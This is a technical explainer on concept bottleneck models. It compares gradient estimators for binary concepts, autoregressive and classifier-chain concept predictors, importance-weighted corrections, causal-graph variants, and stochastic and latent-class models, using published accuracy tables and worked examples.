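A test with only one concept favors REINFORCE. With 112 concepts, the gradient estimate for each concept is multiplied by the whole loss, which also varies with the other 111. The variance of the estimate therefore grows with the number of dimensions, and Jang and colleagues give this as the reason the method learns slowly. Straight-through instead uses a separate slope for each concept.

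The label predictor in a concept bottleneck is usually small, which makes an alternative practical. For each sampled concept vector, a builder can set one concept to 0 and then to 1 and take the difference between the two losses, which is what the true gradient requires. Doing this for 112 concepts takes 112 additional label predictions per sample but no additional run of the image network. Some noise remains because the other concepts are still sampled. Havasi and colleagues use REINFORCE only for a side channel (see "When the concepts do not determine the label").

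### Which estimator trains better

Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on networks with binary units and no concept labels. The tasks were to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half and to model whole digits. The units were binary at evaluation. The numbers are losses in nats, so lower is better.

| Estimator | Completing digits | Modelling digits |
|---|---|---|
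| REINFORCE | 72.0 | 112.2 |
| MuProp | 58.9 | 109.7 |
| Straight-through | 58.9 | 116.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, plain | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 59.3 | 111.5 |

*MuProp* (2015) describes an unbiased estimator that uses a linear approximation of the loss as its baseline. The estimator matched the straight-through estimator on the first task and beat it by 6 nats on the second.

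The plain Gumbel-softmax did best on both tasks, but it exposes later layers to soft values during training. The version suited to hard concepts was slightly worse than simple straight-through on the first task and better on the second. For units with ten mutually exclusive options, it was better on both tasks, by 2.1 and 3.1 nats. This favours it for groups such as back patterns, but the choice is less clear for separate yes/no concepts. The differences may be smaller in a concept bottleneck, where the concept loss gives each unit its own exact gradient.

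### Rounded and soft concepts in CREAM

Most jointly trained hard models use the Gumbel-softmax version. Vandenhirtz and colleagues use it for both their stochastic model, which learns correlations between concepts, and the hard baseline. Park uses it for the latent-class model, which groups inputs by typical combinations of concepts. Park also lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* tests the simpler rounded form. Its model, CREAM, lets the builder specify which concepts may influence one another and which labels they may influence. The soft variant passes on σ(ℓ), while the hard variant passes on the rounded value and trains with the straight-through estimator. The data are photographs of clothing, labelled with one of two concept lists. One list leaves some classes indistinguishable, and the other adds concepts for the season. Results are averages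 over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Concept list | Variant | Label accuracy | Per-concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Soft | 92.43% (0.23) | 99.07% (0.03) |
| Incomplete | Hard | 92.15% (0.17) | 98.98% (0.01) |
| With seasons | Soft | 92.38% (0.16) | 98.08% (0.06) |
| With seasons | Hard | 91.29% (0.73) | 96.70% (0.17) |

The soft variant also stayed slightly more accurate when people corrected concepts. Both variants reached their highest accuracy after the same number of corrections, six with the first list and nine with the second.

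Rounding a concept prediction at 0.5 can't change whether it counts as correct, so the 1.4-point drop in concept accuracy with the season concepts must come from training. One possible cause is the straight-through gradients from the label loss.

The two variants also differ in their settings, because each used its own best configuration. With the season concepts, the soft variant had 128 internal features and the hard one had 43. Both variants have a side channel, a set of unnamed variables that carry label information past the concepts, and the soft variant's was four times as large (40 inputs against 10). The side channel can hide a loss of accuracy from rounding, because it can supply label information that the rounded concepts no longer carry. The table shows that rounded straight-through can train a usable model, but not how much rounding reduces accuracy.

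### Training on smooth values and thresholding later

Some models keep concepts continuous throughout training and make them binary only afterwards. Their gradients match their forward pass, but at prediction time the label predictor receives binary inputs instead of the continuous ones it was trained on.

In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2024) use on/off indicators to choose which concepts count for each image. The model has one level for the whole image and one for patches of it, and the concepts active at the image level limit which ones the patch level may use. Training draws one plain Gumbel-softmax sample per indicator at τ = 0.1. At prediction time, an indicator is 1 if its probability exceeds 0.05, with no sampling.

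At that temperature, most samples are close to 0 or 1. For a probability of 0.5, only about 15% fall between 0.05 and 0.95. The threshold creates a larger mismatch between training and prediction. If ten indicators each have a probability of 0.1 for an image, on average one is on during training and almost never all ten, but all ten are always on at prediction time.

The upper-level concepts for birds are the names of the 200 species, and this rule left about half of them active for each image. A reader learns little from an explanation that lists some 100 species for one photograph. Accuracy didn't drop noticeably. It averaged 79.5% at the upper level over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and Panousis and colleagues saw no significant change with thresholds below 0.05.

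These results provide little evidence about hard concepts, however, because the indicators multiply CLIP's continuous similarity scores. The label predictor receives either 0 or a soft value, so a small difference between the scores of two active concepts can still carry label information. The sampling formula, as printed, also uses the logarithm of the probability where it needs the logit. Implemented literally, it would switch on a concept whose probability is 0.9 in only 47% of draws.

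A newer proposal avoids random sampling. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, replace the step during training with

h(x) = σ(α₁ · tanh(α₀ · x))

and switch to the real step afterwards. They object to straight-through because its forward and backward passes don't match, and to the usual smooth substitute, a steep sigmoid σ(βx), because its gradient vanishes away from zero. Their function has a slope of α₀α₁/4 at zero, while its gradient far from zero shrinks as e^(−2α₀|x|). A small α₀ with a large α₁ therefore gives a steep step whose gradient fades slowly.

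With α₀ = 1.5 and α₁ = 5, the slope at zero equals that of a sigmoid with β = 7.5. At x = 2, the gradient is about 0.0005, which is over 200 times the sigmoid's 0.000002 but still small. Making α₀ tiny doesn't solve this, because α₁ must then be so large that training becomes unstable.

For a concept bottleneck, the weakness is again in the values used during training. Park and colleagues suggest α₀α₁ of about 22, which can keep outputs within 0.1 of 0 or 1 unless x is within 0.1 of zero. This still leaves differences of up to 0.1, more than the 0.04 that separated cats from dogs in the earlier example. A label predictor could learn to rely on these differences, which would disappear when a real step replaced the function. In the bottleneck built with this function, the binary features have no annotations, and an AI system interprets them after training. The bottleneck's accuracy therefore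 doesn't show how well the function trains concepts that people have named and labelled.

Straight-through models that sample in training and average over samples at prediction time have neither mismatch. CREAM's hard variant, which rounds both in training and at prediction time, also has neither.

### How far the label loss changes binary concepts

With a gradient estimator, the label loss can distort binary concepts as well as soft ones, and the weight λ on the concept loss limits this distortion. Park varied λ for the latent-class model on CIFAR-10 and kept the other settings fixed. The last column gives label accuracy averaged over the course of corrections.

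| λ | Per-concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Average during corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| 0.3 | 86.5% | 74.2% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 86.5% | 71.2% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 86.4% | 69.3% | 84.2% |

Lowering λ from 3 to 0.1 raises label accuracy by 5.7 points, seven times the gap between Park's soft and hard models on the same dataset. Concept accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, which is less than half a concept per image out of 143.

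This could mean that the label loss makes the concept predictor more accurate on the most useful concepts and less accurate on ones that hardly matter. It could also mean that a few concepts have begun to encode the class. The calibration error of the concept probabilities rises from 1.0% to 1.7%, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it. The higher average during corrections doesn't rule out the second explanation, because all four runs also trained the label predictor on true concepts, which prepares it for corrected values whatever the concept predictor has learned. Running the shuffled-label test at each λ would help distinguish the two explanations.

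Park's main comparison reports 71.5% for the latent-class model, close to the sweep's result for λ = 1, although the search for the most accurate settings included λ = 0.1. A small difference between two jointly trained models may therefore reflect their values of λ more than the form of their concepts.

### Signs that training has failed

A concept that takes the same value for every image may have stopped learning. The concept loss usually prevents this, since its gradient p − c stays large when a confident prediction is wrong. The risk is higher with a very small λ or without concept labels. A concept's predicted probability can also stay below 0.5 because the concept is rare, so it helps to check whether the average predicted probability matches the concept's frequency in the annotations. More of the internal variables that feed the concepts became constant in CREAM's hard variant than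 in its soft one. The paper concludes that hard concepts need fewer variables, but vanishing gradients could produce the same pattern.

Large differences between runs are another warning sign. With the season concepts, the standard deviation of CREAM's label accuracy was 0.73 points for the hard variant and 0.16 for the soft one. A single run of the hard variant could have shown almost no loss or twice the average loss. When the spread is large, a builder using Gumbel-softmax can raise the final temperature or average the gradient over more samples. Vandenhirtz and colleagues use 100 samples per image on the smaller datasets but only 10 on CIFAR-100 to save memory.

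The most direct way to test a model trained on smooth values is to measure its validation accuracy with those values and again with the binary values the finished model will use. If accuracy is much lower with the binary values, the label predictor has come to depend on values between 0 and 1. Refitting the label predictor on the binary values, with the concept predictor frozen, may recover some of the lost accuracy and needs no gradient through the binary step.

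## Predicting concepts one after another

A hard model predicts a separate probability for each concept and samples the concepts independently, so even with better training it can sample a bird whose back is both solid and striped. To fix this, Havasi and colleagues proposed an autoregressive concept predictor, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the values already sampled as inputs to the next prediction.

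The method rests on the product rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole concept vector into one factor per concept:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1}).

A standard concept predictor leaves out the earlier concepts and uses p(cₖ | x) for every factor. The product rule holds for any distribution, so the autoregressive version can in principle represent any dependence between concepts.

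### From input to label, step by step

The main network runs once and turns the input into a list of features. Each concept has its own small two-layer network, whose inputs are these features and the 0/1 values of all earlier concepts. The early warning task has 100 features, so the first concept's network has 100 inputs and the 22nd concept's has 121. Each of these small networks has 20 hidden units. For birds, the features come from the Inception network, and each small network has 50 hidden units.

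During training, each concept's network receives the true values of the earlier concepts, taken from the annotations. For example, the network for "striped back" learns to predict the "striped back" annotation from the photograph's features and the "solid back" annotation. Because these values are known in advance, training needs no sampling and no gradient through a binary value. The label predictor learns separately, also from true concepts.

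At prediction time the model has no annotations, so it draws the concept values itself. It computes the probability of the first concept, draws a 0 or 1, passes the result to the second network, and continues to the end of the list. Each pass produces one complete concept vector. The model averages its label predictions over 200 such vectors, as the plain hard model does.

The first network gives "solid" a probability of 0.6 for the bird's back. If every back in the training data is either solid or striped, the second network learns that a back is striped exactly when it is not solid.

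| Solid | Striped | Sampled separately | Sampled in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 24% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 24% | 0% |

The solid-backed species now gets the correct probability of 0.59, instead of the 0.78 that separate sampling gave.

A sigmoid never returns exactly 0 or 1, so a real network only comes close to this. If it gives "striped" a probability of 0.01 after "solid" and 0.99 otherwise, 1% of samples contain an impossible pair.

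### Classifier chains

The design comes from multilabel classification, where one item can have several labels, such as a news article with several tags. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues introduced it in 2009 in *Classifier Chains for Multi-label Classification*. They trained one yes/no classifier per label and gave each one the earlier labels as extra inputs, using true values in training and predicted values afterwards.

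Their chain makes a single pass and keeps the more probable value at each step. Dembczyński, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Bayes Optimal Multilabel Classification via Probabilistic Classifier Chains*, formulated the chain probabilistically and showed that a single pass can miss the most probable combination of labels. In their example, three labels have only three possible combinations: (0, 0, 1) with probability 0.40, (1, 1, 0) with 0.35 and (1, 0, 1) with 0.25. The first label is 1 with probability 0.60, so the chain sets it to 1 and ends at (1, 1, 0) instead of the more probable (0, 0, 1).

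Checking every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each added label, and Dembczyński and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 labels. A concept bottleneck model can handle 112 concepts because it needs an average over combinations rather than the single best one, and it can estimate that average by sampling combinations in proportion to their probability. Thresholding at every step instead of sampling saves time but reintroduces the mistake.

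Dembczyński and colleagues also worked out which measures of accuracy should benefit from modelling dependence between labels. Separate classifiers can estimate each label's own probability, which is all a model needs to get as many single labels right as possible. To get all labels right at once, a model must find the most probable combination, which depends on how the labels depend on one another. An autoregressive concept predictor should therefore raise all-concepts accuracy much more than per-concept accuracy.

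Per-concept accuracy can still rise when the classifiers are weak. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019) explain this in their review, *Classifier Chains*, using two bits and two labels, "at least one bit is 1" and "exactly one bit is 1". No linear classifier can predict the second label from the bits alone. A linear classifier can predict it if the first label is an extra input, because the second label equals twice the first minus the sum of the bits. Stronger classifiers gain less from having other labels as inputs.

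### Correcting a concept late in the order

Correcting the first concept is easy because the model fixes it at the true value and draws the others as usual. Confirming a solid back therefore also rules out a striped one. A correction to a later concept is harder to use because the model draws the earlier concepts first.

Havasi and colleagues solve this with normalised importance sampling. The model goes through the list as before, but each corrected concept takes the value the person gave. Each sample m then receives a weight equal to the probability that the model would have drawn the corrected values itself:

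w_m = ∏_{k in I} p(ĉₖ | x, c₁⁽ᵐ⁾, …, cₖ₋₁⁽ᵐ⁾),

where I is the set of corrected concepts and ĉₖ is the true value of concept k. The label prediction is the weighted average

p(y | x, corrections) ≈ Σ_m w_m · p(y | c⁽ᵐ⁾) / Σ_m w_m.

Suppose a person sets the second concept, "striped back", to 1. Of 200 samples, about 120 have a solid back. The model gives "striped" a probability of 0 after "solid", so these samples get weight 0, and the other 80 get weight 1. In every sample that still counts, the back is striped and not solid, and the probability of the solid-backed species drops from 0.59 to 0.05. The correction therefore also changes "solid back", which comes earlier in the order.

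Weaker dependencies shift probabilities without settling them. Suppose a bird has a black crown with probability 0.3, and a black throat with probability 0.9 if the crown is black and 0.1 if it isn't. A person then confirms that the throat is black:

| Crown | Share of samples | Weight of each sample | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 0.9 | 79% |
| Not black | 70% | 0.1 | 21% |

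Bayes' rule gives the same result. The model draws each sample independently, so the method involves no Markov chain, although Makonnen and colleagues call it "importance-weighted MCMC sampling".

The method becomes unreliable when few samples agree with the correction. Suppose the model gives "solid" a probability of 0.995 for a back that is actually striped, and gives "striped" a probability of 0.0001 after "solid". A person then corrects the back to striped. On average, only one of 200 samples has a back that isn't solid, and that sample almost alone determines the values of all the other concepts. In 37% of runs, every sample has a solid back, which is impossible for a striped one. All the samples then have the same tiny weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights hides the problem by giving each sample a normal-looking weight of 1/200. If the weights were exactly 0, the prediction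 would be undefined.

This risk matters in practice because confident mistakes are the ones people most need to correct. Each further correction multiplies the weights by another factor, which can leave a few samples with most of the total weight. The risk shrinks again once a person has corrected nearly every concept, because the samples then hardly differ. A builder can guard against it by logging the average weight before normalisation, which estimates the probability the model assigned to the corrections, and drawing more samples when that average is very small.

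### Accuracy gains on birds and vital signs

In the experiments of Havasi and colleagues, the autoregressive predictor improved both measures on both datasets:

| Dataset | Model | All-concepts accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Early warning | Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% |
| Birds | Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Birds | Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

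It also gave the highest label accuracy of all their models as people corrected concepts.

Part of the improvement may have causes other than modeling the dependence between concepts. The autoregressive bird model trained for 200 epochs and the plain hard model for 150. On the early warning task both trained for 20 epochs, but the autoregressive model's small networks add a layer for each concept. Training the same small networks without the earlier concepts as inputs would show how much of the gain comes from dependence.

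The autoregressive model gets every concept right in 81.4% of the bird photographs and the species right in 81.7%. We would expect such similar figures if the model in effect chose a species and reproduced the concept vector shared by all photographs of that species. The 13-point rise may therefore mean that the predicted concepts are now consistent with one another, rather than that the model recognises more attributes.

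Vandenhirtz and colleagues found smaller gains, and a loss on CIFAR-10. Their results are averages over ten runs, each given as hard / autoregressive:

| Dataset | Per-concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Calibration error of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 61.4% / 62.2% | 58.4% / 59.6% | 22.4% / 13.5% |
| Birds | 95.0% / 95.3% | 67.7% / 69.2% | 2.4% / 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5% / 85.3% | 69.7% / 68.9% | 4.9% / 6.1% |

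The small changes in per-concept accuracy are what Dembczyński and colleagues would predict. The loss in label accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from independent training. Calibration improved greatly on the synthetic data, where Vandenhirtz and colleagues built in strong dependencies, but worsened slightly on both image datasets. An autoregressive predictor therefore needs the same calibration check as a plain one.

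Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not test an ordinary soft model, but Park tested one with similar networks and quotes their autoregressive results for comparison. Park's soft model scored 67.5% on birds and 69.6% on CIFAR-10, so the autoregressive model is 1.7 points ahead on birds and 0.7 points behind on CIFAR-10. On birds, Park's hard model scored 0.5 points lower than Vandenhirtz and colleagues' hard model, which gives a rough idea of how much the two set-ups differ.

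When people corrected the most uncertain concepts first, the autoregressive model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues improved faster than the plain hard model. It improved more slowly than their own stochastic model, which represents dependence between concepts without putting them in order, and caught up only once people had corrected nearly all the concepts.

### Soft and autoregressive models on shared image features

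A comparison in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* includes soft and autoregressive models built on the same frozen image network. The last column shows how well a linear classifier predicts the label from the true concepts.

| Dataset | Soft: label / per-concept | Autoregressive: label / per-concept | From true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, incomplete concepts | 91.19% / 96.74% | 52.25% / 98.94% | 60.00% |
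| Clothing, with seasons | 92.00% / 97.33% | 90.68% / 98.03% | 100.00% |
| Birds | 73.76% / 80.90% | 66.98% / 94.15% | 100.00% |
| Faces (smiling or not) | 79.28% / 79.77% | 81.40% / 80.57% | 84.51% |

The autoregressive model has higher concept accuracy on all four datasets, but higher label accuracy only on faces. On the first clothing dataset, the true concepts don't distinguish some classes and allow only 60% accuracy, so the soft model must have used leaked information to reach 91%. The sequential design therefore did not cause the autoregressive model's 39-point deficit there. Predicting concepts in order recovers information about how they are related, but can't supply information missing from the concept list. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel to supply it (see "When the concepts do not determine the label").

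On birds, the soft model's concept accuracy of 80.9% is far below the 95.2% of Park's soft model. The species predictions therefore probably don't depend only on accurate concepts, so the 6.8-point deficit doesn't measure how much accuracy a faithful hard model loses. The autoregressive model is 1.3 points behind on the second clothing dataset, which gives a fairer comparison because both models predict its concepts well and the true concepts determine the label.

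### Choosing the order

If every factor in the product rule were exact, all orders would give the same distribution. Learned factors contain errors, so the order affects the result. The review by Read and colleagues plots results for a dataset with six labels, which allow 720 orders. Swapping only the last two labels sometimes changed accuracy considerably. The 22 early warning concepts have about 10²¹ possible orders, too many to try.

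The two species from the section on accuracy show how the order can matter. Species A has all three concepts and species B has none. Judged separately, the parts of one photograph give probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.4 for A, and combining them correctly gives 0.89. If the first network in the order uses the whole photograph, it returns 0.89 whichever concept it predicts.

Now suppose that each network relies mainly on its own body part. In the training data, the first concept always equals the other two, so the later networks learn to copy it without using the photograph. If the model starts with the clear part, it gives A a probability of 95%. If it starts with a blurred part, it gives A only 40% and predicts B, even though the clear part is visible in the photograph.

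The example supports the common rule of thumb that concepts that are easy to predict should come first. The review adds that a label that is predicted poorly can still be a useful input for predicting others, which is a reason to place it early. Measuring how strongly two concepts depend on each other doesn't help decide their order, because the measure is the same in both directions.

Another solution is to train several chains with random orders and combine their predictions. Read and colleagues did this by voting, and Dembczyński and colleagues by averaging distributions. A concept bottleneck model could likewise average its label predictions across chains. Combining chains protects against a very bad order, but in the review's six-label example the combined model did only about as well as the average individual chain. It also multiplies training and prediction time by the number of chains.

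Correcting the first concept keeps all the samples, while correcting the last may leave few usable ones. Someone who expects many corrections might therefore start with the concepts that people are likely to correct, but these are often the hard ones, which the rule of thumb puts last.

### Mistakes that spread to later concepts

Each small network is trained on the true values of earlier concepts but receives predicted values at test time. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019) studied the consequences of this mismatch in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*. If each earlier prediction is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the classifier in position j receives error-free inputs with probability (1 − ε)^(j−1). With a 5% error rate, this probability is 34% for the last of 22 concepts. In practice, a wrong input makes the next mistake more likely,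 so errors can build up faster than they would if they were independent.

Senge and colleagues trained chains with 500 random orders on each of three benchmark datasets and compared the error at every position with that of separate classifiers. On two datasets, the chains had higher error from the start, and the gap grew at later positions. On the third, the chains had lower error at the first few positions and higher error later.

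Senge and colleagues also generated data with 5 to 25 labels and 50 training examples. When the labels depended strongly on one another, the chain helped up to about 15 labels. With weaker dependence, it was worse than separate classifiers even at five labels. These results suggest that a chain could do worse than separate classifiers in bottlenecks with 112 concepts, though 50 examples are very few and the study used single-pass chains.

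Sampling limits the effect of a wrong value for an early concept. In a single pass, that value affects the whole prediction, but with 200 samples it affects only the samples that contain it, and the others also contribute to the prediction. The networks can still receive combinations that never occurred in training, such as a photograph of a crow with the early concepts of a gull.

The bird data make this problem worse. The true values of the first few dozen concepts probably narrow the species down so far that the later networks hardly need the photograph. They can then learn to fill in the remaining concepts for whichever species the early ones suggest. An early mistake therefore leads to a consistent list of concepts that describes the wrong bird, and a reviewer who checks only for consistency won't notice.

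To reduce error propagation, Senge and colleagues propose nested stacking, which trains each classifier on the earlier classifiers' predictions instead of the true values. In a model that samples its concepts, this would defeat the purpose of the chain. A predicted "solid back" is based on the photograph alone, so it adds no information about the back that the photograph lacks. The network for "striped back" could do no better than output 0.4 whatever the earlier value was, and the model would again sample impossible pairs.

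The label predictor also learns only from true concepts, so it can't adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes. Vandenhirtz and colleagues explain that joint training would be too slow because the model would have to sample the concepts one by one for every training image.

### Training and prediction time

Havasi and colleagues give approximate times on a V100 graphics processor. The totals multiply the time per epoch by the number of epochs.

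| Dataset | Model | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Soft | 24.2 | 20 | 8 minutes |
| Early warning | Hard | 27.0 | 20 | 9 minutes |
| Early warning | Hard, autoregressive | 173.4 | 20 | 58 minutes |
| Birds | Soft | 52.7 | 60 | 53 minutes |
| Birds | Hard | 51.0 | 150 | 2.1 hours |
| Birds | Hard, autoregressive | 83.2 | 200 | 4.6 hours |

An epoch takes 6.4 times as long as it does for the plain hard model on the early warning task, but only 1.6 times as long on birds, where the large image network takes up most of the time and the small networks add relatively little.

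The extra computation matters more when the image network is frozen. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the autoregressive model took 3.3 times as long to train as a plain soft model when both predicted 7 concepts, 5.3 times as long with 8, 7.9 times with 11 and 14.1 times with the 112 bird concepts. It used at most 25% more memory.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in training time per epoch on birds. The small networks can train at the same time because the annotations supply all the earlier concepts in advance, although Park lists sequential training as a drawback of the method.

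During prediction, however, each network needs the value drawn before it. For birds, the model must complete 112 steps in order, although it can process all 200 samples together at each step. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that running the test set took 15 times as long as with a plain hard model. After a correction, the model must repeat the steps that follow the corrected concept, but it doesn't have to rerun the image network. This delay matters most in an interface where people make many corrections and wait for a new prediction after each.

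### Following a causal graph instead of a list

In their review, Read and colleagues count any directed graph without cycles as a chain, as long as each classifier receives its parents' outputs. Predicting in a fixed order then corresponds to the graph with the most links, where every earlier concept is a parent. This graph has 231 links for 22 concepts and 6,216 for 112. A sparser graph keeps only the links that someone believes exist, so mistakes have fewer paths to spread along.

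De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use such a graph to represent causes. In their motivating example, a standard model predicts lung cancer from both "smoker" and "cough", which may suggest that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer. Their model includes the label as another variable in the graph and predicts each variable from its causes.

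An automated pipeline can build the graph. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP labels the images. A search algorithm then finds which variables are linked. Where the data don't determine the direction of a link, a language model with access to background documents chooses it. The pipeline runs each question through the model ten times and keeps the most frequent answer.

The model passes on soft values. Apart from those at the top of the graph, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents,

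Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ(x) · Vⱼ,

where the values V are probabilities. For the bird's back, the equation "striped = 1 − solid" turns 0.6 into 0.4. These two probabilities are consistent, but the next equation receives both numbers at once, not a solid back in 60% of samples and a striped one in 40%.

Information from the input can also reach the label through the weights θ(x), which a separate network computes from the input. Suppose the label's only parent is a concept that is present in every image, so V = 1. The label's value is then θ(x), which the network can set freely for each image. The label depends on the concept in the graph, but the concept has no influence on which label the model predicts. De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function regardless of the graph, so high label accuracy is no evidence that the graph is correct.

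Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) also predict concepts along a graph in *Causal Concept Graph Models*. They report that their models match the accuracy of ordinary networks, and that correcting an intermediate step improves later predictions and the explanation. These models represent each concept as a vector of numbers, so their values are also soft.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* classifies both designs as having a side channel, and its results support this. On the clothing dataset whose true concepts allow 60% accuracy, the model of De Felice and colleagues reached 92.0%. The model of Dominici and colleagues reached 90.7% with a given graph, but averaged 68.8% when it had to discover the graph, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points. On the clothing datasets, the graph models took 8 to 20 times as long to train as a plain soft model. Neither was run on the bird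 dataset, because one was too slow and the other couldn't represent concepts that influence each other in both directions.

A correction also means something different in a causal graph. If a doctor confirms that a patient has bronchitis, a model with importance sampling raises the probability that the patient smokes, because bronchitis is evidence of smoking. A causal model updates only the variables that bronchitis affects, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Importance sampling suits a person who is correcting a wrong prediction, while the causal model suits someone asking what would happen if a treatment removed the bronchitis.

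A graph can also be combined with hard values. Each small network in the autoregressive predictor could take only the image features and its concept's parents in the graph as inputs. The label predictor, trained on true concepts, would still receive sampled zeros and ones, and importance sampling would work as before. Drawing a sample would take as many steps as there are concepts on the longest path through the graph, which could be far fewer than 112.

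## Modelling how concepts depend on each other without an order

The autoregressive predictor's main weaknesses come from predicting the concepts one at a time. The order changes the result, and prediction takes one step per concept. Two other models also pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor, but they model all the concepts jointly, without an order. The stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues uses a normal distribution, and Park's latent-class model uses a mixture of typical concept combinations.

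### A normal distribution over the logits

A plain hard model computes one fixed logit per concept. The stochastic model treats the logits themselves as uncertain. For each image it draws a whole vector of logits η from a multivariate normal distribution, and then samples each concept from its own logit:

η ~ N(μ(x), S(x)), and cᵢ = 1 with probability σ(ηᵢ).

The mean μ(x) replaces the usual logits, and the covariance matrix S(x) describes which logits tend to be high or low together. If "yellow primary colour" and "yellow crown" have a positive covariance, a draw with a high logit for one usually has a high logit for the other, so most samples have both concepts or neither. The model draws the vector in a single step, and on the bird test set it ran as fast as a plain hard model.

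Training needs the probability of the annotated concepts, which is an average over all possible logits. This average has no closed form, so training approximates it with M draws:

−log p(c | x) ≈ −log [(1/M) · Σₘ Πᵢ p(cᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾)].

Each draw equals μ(x) plus a matrix times random noise, so gradients can reach both the mean and the covariance. The label loss uses binary samples with a straight-through gradient. A third loss term penalises the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix, which discourages dependencies that the data don't support.

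The covariance can be global, with one matrix learned for the whole dataset, or per-input, with a new matrix predicted for every image. A reviewer can inspect the global matrix as a table of correlations between concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the per-input version unless there is good reason to think the dependencies are the same for every image, as in their synthetic data, where the global version responded slightly better to corrections.

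A normal distribution is a poor fit for concepts that strictly exclude each other. In the earlier example, the bird's back is solid with probability 0.6 and striped with probability 0.4. Even in the best case, where the two logits are exact opposites, about 15% of samples contain an impossible pair at a standard deviation of 5, compared with 48% when the model samples the concepts separately. Reducing this to 2% requires a standard deviation of about 39. If the builder knows which concepts exclude each other, a softmax over the group is simpler, and the CREAM model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* has this option.

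### Finding a logit for a corrected concept

A person who corrects a concept answers yes or no, but the covariance matrix links logits. The stochastic model therefore has to turn the answer into a logit before it can update the other concepts. It looks for the logits η′ that make the person's answers most probable, within a region that covers 99% of the predicted distribution:

(η′ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (η′ − μ) ≤ q,

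where the vectors and the matrix contain only the corrected concepts, and q is the 99th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per corrected concept. Each logit may move only in the direction of the answer. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule can violate that condition, as the yellow warbler with a logit of 6 showed.

After a correction to concept i, the logit of another concept j has the mean

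μⱼ + (Sⱼᵢ / Sᵢᵢ) · (ηᵢ′ − μᵢ)

and the variance Sⱼⱼ − Sⱼᵢ² / Sᵢᵢ. With several corrections, matrices replace the single numbers. The label predictor still receives the person's answer as a plain 0 or 1, together with binary samples of the other concepts.

Suppose that "yellow primary colour" and "yellow crown" each have a mean logit of −1 and a variance of 4, with a covariance of 3. Each then has a probability of 35%. If a person confirms that the primary colour is yellow, its logit moves from −1 to the edge of the region, which for a single concept lies 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, at 4.15. The crown's mean logit rises by three quarters of that shift, to 2.86, and the probability of a yellow crown rises to 90%.

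Applying Bayes' rule to the same distribution gives only 53%. The answer "yes" is compatible with many logits, most of them far below 4.15, but the model updates the crown as if the logit were exactly 4.15. Park makes this objection in general terms. The size of the shift also doesn't depend on how surprising the answer is. Confirming a concept that already had a predicted probability of 95% still moves its logit by 2.58 standard deviations.

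Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared four ways of choosing the logit on a bird dataset and found that none was best overall. With the global covariance, setting the logit to near-certainty gave an average label accuracy of 96.7% over the course of corrections, and the confidence region gave 96.3%. With the per-input covariance, near-certainty gave 96.5% and the confidence region gave 96.6%.

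### A mixture of typical combinations

Park's model explains dependence between concepts with K latent classes, which are groups that the model finds for itself and that have no names. Each class stands for a typical combination of concepts, such as the combination that all-black birds share. Within a class, the concepts are independent:

p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · Πⱼ p(cⱼ | k, x), with p(cⱼ = 1 | k, x) = σ(μⱼ(x) + bₖⱼ).

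The weight πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to class k. The logit μⱼ(x) comes from the image, and the offset bₖⱼ raises or lowers it for members of class k. With a single class, the formula reduces to a plain hard model. *Conditional Bernoulli Mixtures for Multi-label Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) earlier used a mixture of this kind to capture dependence between labels.

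A correction changes only the class weights. If I is the set of corrected concepts, the new weights are

πₖ′ = πₖ · Lₖ / Σₗ πₗ · Lₗ, where Lₖ = Π_{j in I} p(cⱼ | k, x).

Two classes are enough for the solid or striped back:

| Latent class | Weight | Probability of solid | Probability of striped | Weight once a person confirms "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid backs | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
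| Striped backs | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.985 |

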